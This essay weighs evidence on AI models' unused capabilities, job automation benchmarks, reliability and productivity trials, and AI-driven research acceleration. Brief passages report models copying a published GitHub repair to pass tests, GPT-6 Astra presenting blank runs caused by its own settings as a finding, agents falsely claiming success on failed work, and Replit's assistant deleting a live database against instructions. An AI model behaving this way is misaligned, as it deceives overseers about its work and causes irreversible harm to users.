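Extra tries also bring fewer and fewer new successes. In Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025), GPT-5 attempted 290 very hard mathematics problems 32 times each. It solved 29 per cent of them on a single try, 39 per cent in at least one of four tries and 46 per cent in at least one of 32. Doubling the number of tries from 16 to 32 added only 1.5 points. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 would never get past 50 per cent, however many tries it had. As a check, it gave the model 100 more tries at each of ten unsolved problems,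 and GPT-5 solved none of them.

The real ceiling was probably somewhat higher. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026) reports that Epoch AI later found errors in 42 per cent of the original problems, and more tries would not have helped GPT-5 match a wrong answer key. By then Claude Fable 5 was solving about 88 per cent of the benchmark's hardest tier, which the GPT-5 experiment had left out. Within months, a new model had reached a score that GPT-5 would almost certainly never have reached through repeated tries.

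*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a general pattern behind such results, in which extra computation helps most when a model succeeds at a task some of the time. A model that is too weak for the task mostly repeats its failures, and one that nearly always succeeds has little to gain. A fixed model's unused capability therefore differs from task to task, and a firm can find out how large it is only by trying.

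### The cost of finding the right answer

Researchers call the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct pass@k. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

The term (1 − p)^k is the chance that every attempt fails. A model that succeeds 2 per cent of the time has a 98 per cent chance of at least one success in 200 tries. By this measure it can do the task, but anyone who asked it once would almost certainly conclude that it couldn't. The gains on FrontierMath shrank because p varies from problem to problem. GPT-5 soon solved the problems with a reasonably high p, and for many of the rest p was zero or close to it.

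A high pass@k helps only someone who can tell which attempt succeeded. If a computer can test each attempt in a second, it can check 200 in a little over three minutes. A person who needs ten minutes for each will check 50 on average before she finds a good one, which takes more than eight hours. She could do most office tasks herself in less time.

The check also has to be very accurate. If a model is right only once in 50 tries, 200 attempts will produce about four right answers and 196 wrong ones. A checker that lets through 2 per cent of the wrong ones will approve about four of them, so about half of the approved answers will be wrong. Taking the most common answer doesn't help much either when the right one is so rare.

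A model can also pass automatic tests without doing the work. When Liu and Han first let their models use the internet, the DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the published repair from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, in 71 per cent of their attempts. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off internet access. A new fault in a firm's own software would have no published repair to copy.

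### 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes equations

Mathematical proof is close to ideal for this approach, since finding a proof can take decades while a computer can check every step of one written in a suitable language. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and for about 90 years nobody knew whether a smooth flow in three dimensions could break down within a finite time. In September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* presented a proof by the company's system that it can.

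According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem, all running on a model that the public could not use. They solved it in 88 hours, sending 2.7 million messages and writing about 130 billion tokens. Patel calculated that a person thinking for eight hours a day would need 4,000 years to think that much. GPT-6 Astra then took another 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can verify it, so nobody had to read the agents' messages to know that the result was right.

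The agents also attempted other famous problems and used about 300 billion tokens in all. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, calculated that these would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At that price, the Navier–Stokes part would cost about $6.5 million. That is cheap for a historic theorem, but few firms have a problem that is worth that much to solve and whose solution a computer can check.

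The result doesn't show how much of this success came from elicitation. OpenAI started the project partly because its internal model had just improved sharply, so the effects of a new model are mixed with those of an enormous amount of computation. A rival effort is better evidence about existing models. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, had spent almost a year on related problems using Claude and Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, mainly running GPT-5.6 Sol. They made a breakthrough in August, before OpenAI's agents started. So a model already on sale could contribute to mathematics at this level, though it took two experts many months to achieve this.

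Video editing, which Patel still needs a person to do, is very different. If a model produced 200 versions of a two-hour interview, somebody would need 400 hours to watch them all, and might still disagree with the audience about which was best. The number of viewers can be measured, but only after Patel has chosen a version.

Part of the job is easier to check. An advertisement that accompanies Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, describes how his team uses an AI product called Grok Bot. The product suggests edits based on a file of Patel's preferences and sends him the best candidates for short clips, which he reviews on his phone. An advertisement is poor evidence of quality, but the arrangement makes sense because a person can judge a short clip quickly and a bad suggestion does almost no harm.

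### What reinforcement learning adds

A related dispute concerns reinforcement learning, the method behind Bricken and Douglas's confidence. The question is whether it teaches new abilities to a base model, which has only learned to predict text, or makes the model do reliably what it could already do occasionally.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models did better with one try, but the base models overtook them when each had tens or hundreds of tries. On one set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion weights was about 9 points ahead at 128 tries. In another experiment, training raised the share of problems solved on the first try from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent but lowered the share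 solved at least once in 256 tries.

They concluded that the training makes existing abilities more dependable but adds no new ones. On AIME, an American mathematics contest, the base model could already solve nearly every problem that the trained model solved. Learning from a stronger model's worked answers did add abilities, but if progress stalled, the best model would have no stronger one to learn from.

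Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, objected that pass@k gives credit for lucky answers. This is a serious problem at high values of k. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses have about a 64 per cent chance of including the right one. Wen and colleagues counted an attempt only if both the answer and the reasoning were correct, and on this measure the trained model stayed ahead at every number of tries up to 1,024. They used another language model to judge the reasoning and confirmed its reliability with manual checks.

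Yue and colleagues anticipated this objection and read some of the reasoning themselves. The base model reasoned correctly at least once on 24 of the 25 hardest primary-school problems it solved. On AIME, they could check only a handful of cases. They found the same pattern in programming, where a lucky guess almost never passes all the tests. But Wen and colleagues cite another study in which a trained model kept its lead on programming problems, so the dispute remains open.

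Later work explains how a model can lose an ability during training. If the model makes eight attempts at a problem and each has a 2 per cent chance of success, all eight will fail 85 per cent of the time, leaving no success to reinforce. Meanwhile, training on other problems changes the model and can make success on this one even less likely. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) found that the losses were concentrated in problems the model rarely solved, and that the model kept more of these abilities if training held it close to its original behaviour on those problems.

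The distinction matters less to an employer than to a researcher. A bookkeeping model that gets the accounts right once in 256 tries is useless, and training that makes it right nearly every time is as valuable as a new ability. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) accordingly proposes counting a problem as solved only if the model gets it right in some minimum share of its tries.

If Yue and colleagues are right, light further training could get much more out of existing models. Even after training, the share of problems the models they tested solved on the first try was over 40 percentage points lower than the share the base model solved in 256 tries. This gap supports Bricken and Douglas's belief that companies could keep improving models task by task without a new breakthrough. The finding also implies a limit, because this method could not take a model beyond what it can already do occasionally. But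 the experiments used models with at most 32 billion weights, and Yue and colleagues thought that larger-scale training, or training in which a model acts over many steps, might add new abilities.

### Work without an automatic test

The evidence that models have large unused capabilities comes mostly from mathematics, programming and cybersecurity, where a computer can check whether an attempt succeeded. Some office work can be checked similarly. If a model matches a month's invoices to a bank statement, a computer can compare the totals, although they can also agree when two errors cancel out. No such test exists for an explanation of why the firm ran short of cash, or for advice about which supplier to drop.

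Models may have unused capabilities in that kind of work too, but researchers have hardly looked for them there because they prefer tasks they can score automatically. Models would also have to get better at judging their own work before firms could use those capabilities cheaply. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, told Patel that models still can't check themselves well enough, and that a model that writes far more code than a person doesn't make its user a hundred times more productive.

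Firms may get much more out of the models they already have if their experts can judge a result as easily as Mollick judged his Auden website. They will gain much less if an expert needs an afternoon to find the flaw in a report, however many versions the model can produce.

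## Whether models can do whole jobs or only parts of them

Epoch AI, the research group behind FrontierMath, has tested whether models could replace its own staff. Its researchers chose tasks that its staff regularly do and judged the models' work by hand against the standard they expect of an employee. Six models attempted 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres and experiment design (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model received about as much background as a new employee would, and its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

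*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65 per cent of the items on the graders' checklists. It warns that the models may have met the easier items, so they aren't necessarily 65 per cent of the way to automating the work. Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of work they produced if a person had submitted it.

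In November, Hong (2026) reported on newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent, 17 points more than GPT-6.2 Astra, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. None of the six models in this round met the employee standard on any task.

### An experiment with the wrong settings

A model can do most of a piece of work and still spoil it. In one of the October tasks, GPT-6 Astra had to run a pilot experiment, a small trial before a larger study, on other models. It allowed those models too few tokens, so 22 per cent of the runs ended without an answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about what the models could do.

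A researcher who saw that a fifth of the runs were blank would probably have checked the settings. The mistake was easy to correct because it involved a single number, but anyone who trusted the write-up would have believed something false about the models. A checklist can't fully capture this kind of failure, because a report may meet most of the items and still reach a worthless conclusion.

The models did best at well-defined work such as coding and data analysis. They did worse when they had to use judgement or pick up a style from examples. Fable 5.1 was shown many of Epoch's published graphics but still produced a chart with too much information, while Epoch's designer had made a simple one. In November the models reused existing ideas in research tasks, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings.

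Two Claude models matched the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. Epoch expects more of its employees than of contractors, so the same analysis could still fall short of what an employee should produce.

These results come from one small AI research organisation and cover only 11 tasks. The choice of tasks also makes the models look somewhat worse. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Removing tasks once a model can do them makes it more likely that every model fails all the remaining ones.

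Still, the models have improved quickly. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* described a smaller trial in February. The researcher Anson Ho gave AI agents three tasks, mostly from his own work. They failed all three, but Ho forecast that this would change by the end of the decade.

### Complete freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index covers a wider range of work. It consists of projects that freelancers had already completed for pay, such as designing a ring, animating an advertisement or drawing a floor plan. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that the index contains 240 projects from 358 freelancers, worth $144,000 in total. According to Scale AI, which developed the index with the Center for AI Safety, the median project took a professional about 11.5 hours and was worth $200.

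A project counts as automated only if human evaluators judge the model's version to be at least as good as the professional's. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported that Claude Fable 5 had succeeded on 15.8 per cent of projects, Claude Opus 4.8 on 8.3 per cent and GPT-5.5 on 6.3 per cent. The best score had been 2.5 per cent when the index came out the previous autumn. Stronger models have appeared since July, so the best score is probably higher now.

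In one project, a client wanted an engagement ring redrawn with a differently cut stone. Fable 5's ring was much better than earlier models' attempts, but its crudely rounded prongs made the work unprofessional. In another, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom and submitted it. The 3D model the picture was supposed to show was misshapen and had no surface textures.

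Hinchcliffe (2026), in *The Looming Labor Cliff*, tells company leaders that AI is now "completing entire remote-work projects unassisted". On the July figures, that is true of about one project in six. Fable 5 had a spending limit of $150 per project. If it spent the full amount every time, each success would cost about $950, while the freelancers' projects were worth $600 on average. Fable 5 often spent less than the limit, but a client would also have to pay somebody to check which projects had succeeded.

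The rise from 2.5 per cent is weak evidence about what a fixed model could do, because both the models and the software around them had improved. With the same software, Fable 5 did almost twice as well as Opus 4.8, which suggests that a large part of the gain came from the newer model. Fable 5 had three times the budget, but its tokens cost more, which offset part of that advantage.

### Harder tasks, finished documents and simulated workers

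GDPx, a test by the research firm SemiAnalysis, concentrates on fields where its makers expect the best models to matter most. Its 206 tasks, produced with 14 specialist data companies, span 11 fields, including chip design, law, finance and materials science (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*). The best score was 12 per cent when the test came out on 1 November. By the end of the month, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 19.3 per cent and Fable 5.2 16.4 per cent.

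These low scores are weak evidence of how well models do ordinary office work, because GDPx excludes fields such as government and real estate by design. A model also loses points when its safety filters stop it from attempting a task, which sometimes happens in biology and cybersecurity. GPT-6.2 Astra leads on GDPx but was well behind Fable 5.2 on Epoch's tasks, so a firm can't choose a model from a single ranking.

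Scores are much higher on APEX-Agents, which covers tasks in investment banking, corporate law and management consulting that take professionals several hours. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* ranks Claude Sonnet 5.5 first with 75.5 per cent. Mercor supplies experts to AI developers, so it has a commercial interest in such tests.

OpenAI's GDPval (2025) consists of 30 tasks from each of 44 occupations. Experts compare a model's finished work, such as a report or spreadsheet, with a professional's. The occupations are all mainly knowledge work and make up less than 5 per cent of US occupations. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2026) estimates that writing the tasks cost more than $500,000.

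Wan and colleagues wanted to cover every American occupation for much less money. In July 2026 they released EconEvals, which includes tests based on people's real questions to chatbots and on questions written by a language model. They also had a language model play a worker using a chatbot. For each task, the model listed the steps and estimated how long each would normally take and how much of that time the chatbot would save. They estimate that in 47 per cent of occupations, current models could save substantial time on at least half of the tasks.

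This is an estimate of exposure, and it depends on how accurately a language model can simulate a worker's day. A simulation of a nurse's day, for example, may be wrong about how long a real nurse waits for a signature. But EconEvals considers only chatbots, and agents that can use a firm's software might save time on more tasks. The ten models whose answers it scored also include OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are old by now.

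### Why the scores are so far apart

Much of the difference comes from how much context the models receive. A freelance project has a written brief, all the necessary files and a clear result. Someone at the client's firm has already done part of the job by deciding what was needed and explaining it to a stranger. Epoch's models got only what a new employee would get, and had to work out their employer's preferences from examples.

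The results also depend on who does the grading. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge for the Remote Labor Index and adjusted it until its overall pass rate for earlier models matched that of the human evaluators. The judge then gave GPT-5.5 a success rate of 17.9 per cent, almost three times the evaluators' figure, and gave Opus 4.8 more than double theirs. A judge has to open the 3D file in the right program and inspect the shapes to notice the fake bathroom picture, and models are still poor at this kind of work. The judge ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it can be used to tell which model is better, but not whether a client would accept the work.

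EconEvals has the same limitation, since AI judges compare each answer with one from an older model. OpenAI found that its automated grader for GDPval agreed with experts about 5 percentage points less often than experts agreed with one another. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that it is also becoming harder to measure the best models' skills in AI research.

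Finally, a model's work can be better than a person's and still not be good enough to use. Suppose experts prefer a model's report to an accountant's in half of all comparisons. That doesn't mean half of the model's reports are usable, because some of the accountant's may have been poor and the model's only slightly better. Work can also be worse than a person's and still be good enough. A small shop might happily pay $20 for an animation a little worse than the $200 one, but it would count as a failure on the Remote Labor Index. Epoch's standard is the most useful of these for an employer who wants to hand over a task, because it measures whether the employer would accept the result.

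### Succeeding every time

A firm that hands over a task also needs to know that the model will succeed next week. Reliability is how consistently a model succeeds across repeated tries and small changes in a task. Pass@k rewards a model for one success in k attempts, but an employer usually needs all of them to succeed. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then:

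chance that all k attempts succeed = p^k

A model that succeeds 90 per cent of the time will almost certainly get at least one of five attempts right, but it has only a 59 per cent chance of getting all five right.

Suppose a better model answers 97 per cent of a firm's routine questions correctly on a single try. If its mistakes fall at random, it has only an 86 per cent chance of answering a question correctly five times in a row. If it always fails on the same few questions, it will answer the other 97 per cent correctly every time. Asking each question only once won't show which is the case.

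Narayanan's claim that reliability has improved much more slowly than accuracy rests on a study he co-wrote, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). The team tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They ran each task five times, reworded the instructions, made some of the tools fail and had the models rate their own confidence. The tasks came from the GAIA test of general assistants and from a simulated airline's customer service desk.

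They calculated how consistent a model is on each task from p, the share of runs in which it succeeded:

consistency = (2p − 1)²

A model that succeeds in all five runs scores 1 for consistency, and so does one that fails in all five. A model that succeeds in four of the five scores only 0.36. This scoring makes sense if the firm knows the result in advance, because it can give its staff the tasks that the model always fails, but it can't plan for a task that goes wrong one time in five.

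Over the two years, overall reliability improved moderately on the customer service tasks and hardly at all on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a more capable model has more ways to approach a task. Most models handled tool failures well, but many were still sensitive to how a request was worded. Such an agent might handle "cancel my subscription" correctly but get "end my plan" wrong.

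Recent models have become better at estimating how often they are right, but on GAIA they have not improved at recognising which of their answers are wrong. A model that assigns 80 per cent confidence to every answer and is right 80 per cent of the time has estimated its accuracy correctly, but its user still has to check every answer.

Only 26 of the study's 50 airline tasks were free of errors, and each test used only one scaffold. The newest models it tested, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, are older than those Epoch tested, so current models may be more reliable than the study suggests.

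### Fifty steps in a row

Small error rates matter more in long tasks. Suppose closing a month's accounts takes 50 steps, and an error in any of them makes the result wrong. A model that gets each step right 98 per cent of the time will get all 50 right only 36 per cent of the time (0.98^50). Raising its accuracy on each step to 99.5 per cent would barely show in a test of single steps, but it would raise the chance of getting all 50 right to 78 per cent.

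This calculation is too simple, because it assumes that nobody corrects errors. If the first model noticed and repaired three in four of its errors, only 0.5 per cent of its steps would stay wrong. It too would then finish correctly 78 per cent of the time, even though it made just as many errors to begin with. An accountant who makes a typing mistake usually finds it when the totals don't match, and a model can do the same.

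The Remote Labor Index also counts against the simple calculation. If errors simply accumulated, models should do worst on the projects that took people longest, but their success rate stayed flat or rose slightly with project length. Models could not do some work that a professional does quickly, such as transcribing music, but they finished some coding and digital art in minutes that would take a person hours. In programming, however, tasks that take people longer do tend to be harder for models.

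Models can repair only the errors they detect. The Center for AI Safety found that models rated their own work too highly, so it added a second agent to inspect each result as a demanding client would and send it back for revision, which improved the results. In one analysis in the *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* from Zapier, which sells software for connecting business programs, GPT-5.4 wrongly reported success in 84 per cent of its failures, Claude Opus in 72 per cent and Gemini in 91 per cent. High figures are to be expected, because a model would often have corrected an error it detected. But they still mean that a manager can't rely on a model's own report to decide which results to check.

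Epoch's November test also found that models preferred their own output to better work by people. A second copy of the same model may therefore approve faults it should catch. Some errors can't be repaired even if the model detects them. Rabanser and colleagues cite Replit's programming assistant, which deleted a live database despite instructions not to. An agent about to send a payment or delete a file needs to get that step right the first time or have a person approve it.

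### What a job adds to its tasks

Employees know a great deal that nobody has written down. A bookkeeper may leave an overdue invoice alone because she remembers that the owner promised this customer an extra month. A model with access to every document in the firm would still send a reminder. The firm could write this knowledge down, but it would first have to realise that the model needed it. This is one reason Patel cares so much about learning on the job.

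Employees also decide what to work on. The bookkeeper notices that the firm is paying two suppliers for the same service and spends an afternoon looking into it, though nobody asked her to. Tests rarely measure this because they begin with an assigned task. Even Mollick's demonstrations mostly began with a project he had chosen.

Epoch AI's InnovationEval comes closer because it lets the model choose the method. In the test, which Owen and Bye (2026) describe in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, agents tried to invent a technique for training AI that would match one from a recent paper they had never seen. The paper's technique has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time on experiments, but their best attempts achieved only 15 per cent of the paper's improvement. These early results cover a single technique, and a typical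 office worker does not have to invent anything comparable. Still, they suggest that models can struggle to find a good approach even when they can measure whether it works.

Somebody also has to take responsibility for mistakes. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that succeeds on 90 per cent of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant whose work a person checks, but would be unacceptable working on its own. On their customer service tasks, the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

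Whether a firm can give a model responsibility for a job depends partly on how much its mistakes would cost. If an airline's AI agent handled 10,000 refunds a month and overpaid 1 per cent of them by $40, the airline would lose $4,000 a month. That might well be less than the wages it saved, so the airline could accept the loss. An accounting firm that filed one tax return in a hundred wrongly could face penalties and lose its clients' trust. The same model could therefore work alone in one firm and need constant supervision in another.

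Current models can do many parts of office jobs and some whole projects, but on this evidence they can't yet replace most office workers. That fits Patel's view better than the claim that today's models could automate all white-collar work. Firms could still cut jobs, though. If a model handled the invoices that take up a third of ten bookkeepers' time, the firm might divide the remaining work among seven people. This only works if the tasks are easy to regroup, and regrouping is harder in a firm with one bookkeeper.

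A firm can also use the time it saves to do more of the same kind of work. Epoch now partly automates its basic charts, but in October it was still advertising for designers.

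## Whether people who use the models produce more

A model that can do only parts of a job is still valuable to a firm if it helps staff get more done. People tend to be poor judges of how much time AI saves them, so randomised trials give better evidence than simply asking them. In these trials, researchers randomly choose who may use AI, or for which tasks, so a consistent difference in the results probably comes from the AI.

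### Nineteen per cent slower

The evaluator METR ran the best-known trial between February and June 2025. Sixteen experienced programmers listed 246 tasks from open-source projects they already worked on, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Willison recounts in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* that the programmers expected AI to save them 24 per cent of their time and afterwards believed it had saved 20 per cent. The tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI.

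The projects explain part of this. They were ten years old on average and had more than a million lines of code. The programmers had worked on them for about five years and had knowledge of the code that the AI lacked. They accepted less than 44 per cent of what it wrote and spent 9 per cent of their time checking and cleaning up its work. AI slowed them down most on the tasks they knew best. METR also had an AI agent attempt a few of the tasks alone, and its code often passed every automated test but very rarely passed human review.

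Willison suspected that the programmers needed more practice. More than half had never used Cursor, the main AI tool in the trial, and the one person with over 50 hours' experience of it did get faster. Nate Rush, who helped run the trial, replied that earlier studies had found gains among people with no more experience than these programmers. He also pointed out that programmers who use AI for years may get worse at working without it. A trial would then show a bigger gain from AI even if they produced no more with it than before.

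The 19 per cent figure is weak evidence about current models, which can do far more than those of early 2025, but the programmers' mistake about their own speed is still relevant. When METR reviewed the evidence in May 2026, it knew of no other study that had compared the time people thought AI saved them with the time it actually saved them.

### Programmers who refused to work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools, 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the programmers had taken part in the first trial. In February 2026, Becker, Rush and colleagues reported in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that they did not trust the result.

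METR (2026) estimates that the returning programmers took about 18 per cent less time when they could use AI, and the new ones about 4 per cent less. METR calls the first figure "a speedup of -18%", where the minus sign means that the time fell. Both estimates are very uncertain, and on these numbers alone, AI might have made no difference. The true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 38 per cent less time to 9 per cent more for the returning group, and from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more for the new group.

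The larger problem was that many programmers no longer wanted to do half of their work without AI, even for $50 an hour. METR had paid $150 an hour in the first trial, so the lower pay may also have put people off. Some refused to take part. Of those who took part, between 30 and 50 per cent said they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One left out tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take twenty.

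Leaving out such tasks can hide most of the gain. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand. AI saves 10 per cent of the time on eight of them and 90 per cent on the other two. If she submits only the eight, the trial will measure a saving of 10 per cent. Across all ten, AI would cut her time from 100 hours to 74, a saving of 26 per cent.

METR thinks the true gain was probably larger than its estimates, but it can't tell how much larger. Some programmers ran AI agents in the background while they worked on something else, so they found it hard to say how long a task had taken. Another programmer finished none of the tasks METR had assigned them to do without AI.

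METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a November 2026 pilot in which nobody had to give up AI. METR randomly gave each participant either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, and eight hours to speed up a program that fine-tunes a model. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast.

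The pilot covers only one task, whose result a computer can measure, and it can't show how much either model helps compared with no AI. But it suggests that a good part of the recent gain comes from better models rather than from people learning to use the old ones. If progress had stopped at Opus 4.6, these participants would have needed another way to get the rest of that improvement.

### Customer support and consulting

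The best-known experiments outside software are older. One produced the 14 per cent gain in customer support that Acemoglu used in his estimate. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed 5,179 support agents at a company that introduced an AI assistant in stages, so they could compare agents who had it with those still waiting. The assistant suggested replies during customer chats. Problems resolved per hour rose by 34 per cent among new and less skilled agents but hardly at all among the most experienced, probably because the assistant mostly suggested what good agents already did.

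Consultants showed a similar pattern. A team led by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, which included Mollick, gave 758 people at Boston Consulting Group realistic tasks and let some of them use GPT-4. On tasks that suited the model, the consultants who had it completed 12 per cent more tasks, worked 25 per cent faster and produced better work. The weaker consultants improved the most. On a problem that the team expected GPT-4 to get wrong, consultants who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer.

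Both experiments tested models that are now several generations old and mainly offered text or advice for a person to use. An agent that produces a whole report changes the user's job, because somebody has to notice when the report misses the point. That ought to favour experts, as Mollick argues, but these trials can't show whether it does. They do show that workers in ordinary firms can gain a useful amount from a weak model.

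### Three times as fast, but not three times as useful

Surveys produce much larger numbers. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including programmers, researchers and founders, between February and April 2026. The median respondent said AI made them three times as fast. METR also asked in three ways how much more valuable respondents' work had become, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times as valuable.

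People who use AI can work much faster but produce only slightly more of value, because AI changes which tasks they choose to do. Suppose a researcher used to work 40 hours a week. With AI she does the same work in 30 hours and spends the other ten building charts and dashboards that would have taken 80 hours by hand. She has done 120 hours' worth of work in 40, so she can truthfully say she is three times as fast. But she didn't make the charts and dashboards before because they weren't worth 80 hours of her time. If they are worth as much to her project as five hours of her old work, the value of what she produces has risen by only about 12 per cent.

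Even the answers about value may be too high. METR's own staff gave the lowest answers of any group, perhaps because they remembered how wrong the programmers had been in 2025. Seven respondents gave answers of ten times or more to at least two of the value questions. Two of them had published work that METR could look at, and METR was confident that both had exaggerated. Only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed replied, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply.

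Records of what people did with AI don't depend on memory, but they can mislead in a similar way. METR (2026) used a language model to estimate, from a month of Claude Code sessions by seven staff members, how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each task. The sessions leave out everything people did without AI. People also tend to do work they specialise in, so they would have needed less time than the engineer in the estimate.

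Some of the time people save goes into checking the model's work. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that reviewing code has become the bottleneck at Anthropic, since Claude now writes it faster than people can read it. An employee may also finish early, which is good for her but doesn't raise the firm's output. The median respondent to METR's survey would have given up 29 per cent of a month's salary to keep AI for that month. METR considers this weak evidence about productivity, since the employer gets most of the benefit of any extra work. Respondents may have valued AI partly because it made their jobs more pleasant.

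### Eight times as much code

The heaviest users of AI are the companies that make it. Patel, who bases part of his forecast on their figures, notes that the top tenth of AI users among OpenAI's researchers went from using about $1,000 worth of coding agents a day to more than $7,000 over the summer of 2026. These figures don't measure what the researchers produced with the agents.

In September, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). The figure was below 1 per cent in February. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, explains the method. Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its July 2026 work records, internal messages and other documents and sorted them into categories. Claude then studied how people did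 each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude graded how far AI had taken it over.

Claude counts as leading a task if it does most of it from a general instruction while a person supervises. It did none of the measured work entirely alone. The figure measures how Anthropic divides its work between people and AI, not whether the company gets more research done as a result. Since the researcher and the grader were both Claude, they could also miss the same things.

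Anthropic publishes a figure for output too. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer added eight times as much code per day to the company's programs as in 2024. Anthropic itself calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried to work out what the figure implies for research, using a standard economic formula:

increase in research output = (increase in code)^(share of time once spent on coding)

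If researchers used to spend half their time on code and AI helps with nothing else, eight times as much code means about 2.8 times as much research (the square root of 8). The formula accounts for extra code being worth less and less when the thinking, planning and discussion around it don't increase. Kwa settled on about 2.5 times because AI probably speeds up unimportant code more than important code. Others at METR disagree.

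This estimate could easily be too high. In METR's first trial, programmers wrote more lines for a given task when they could use AI, perhaps 1.8 times as many. If that is also true at Anthropic, the real increase in code is about 4.4 times, and Kwa's estimates for research fall to around two times. Kwa has also seen METR staff use AI to write code they would never have written by hand, such as code for a diagram of how all the tasks in a project depend on one another.

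AI research also needs computers. Kwa uses a rough formula from Greenblatt in which the pace of progress depends on researchers' output to the power of 0.55 and on computing power to the power of 0.45. With the same computers, 2.8 times as much output from each researcher would make progress only about 1.8 times as fast. An eightfold increase in code could therefore less than double the pace of progress, which is what the company cares about most.

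### Twice the pace of progress

METR has since tried to measure that pace directly. From mid-August to late October 2026, Anthropic gave a METR team benchmark scores for unreleased models and data on how it trained them. The team also interviewed about 15 employees. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

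Anthropic combines the results of many tests into a single score for each model. In the main calculation, which *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes, these scores rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate fell to 1.4 when the team included models from other companies (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

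METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration of AI R&D at Anthropic in October 2026. It attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, but this was a judgement rather than a measurement. One researcher at Anthropic thought hiring was probably the biggest cause. Outsiders can't easily decide who is right. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from competitors.

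In informal polls on the company's messaging system, Anthropic's staff reported a far greater change, saying on average that its best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Both figures could be right. One researcher said that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now tried far more ideas. But an experiment that takes an hour to set up may still have to wait for a training run, and most new research ideas don't work. A similar poll earlier in the year had given a figure of four times. Redwood Research complained in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that the company had not explained what the question was or how long people had spent answering it.

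### How far an ordinary firm could follow

Anthropic has almost every advantage that an ordinary firm lacks. Its staff get new models before anyone else and know unusually well how to use them. Much of its work is programming, and it can often test whether a change to a model helped. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports METR's warning that this acceleration may be limited to tasks that a computer can grade.

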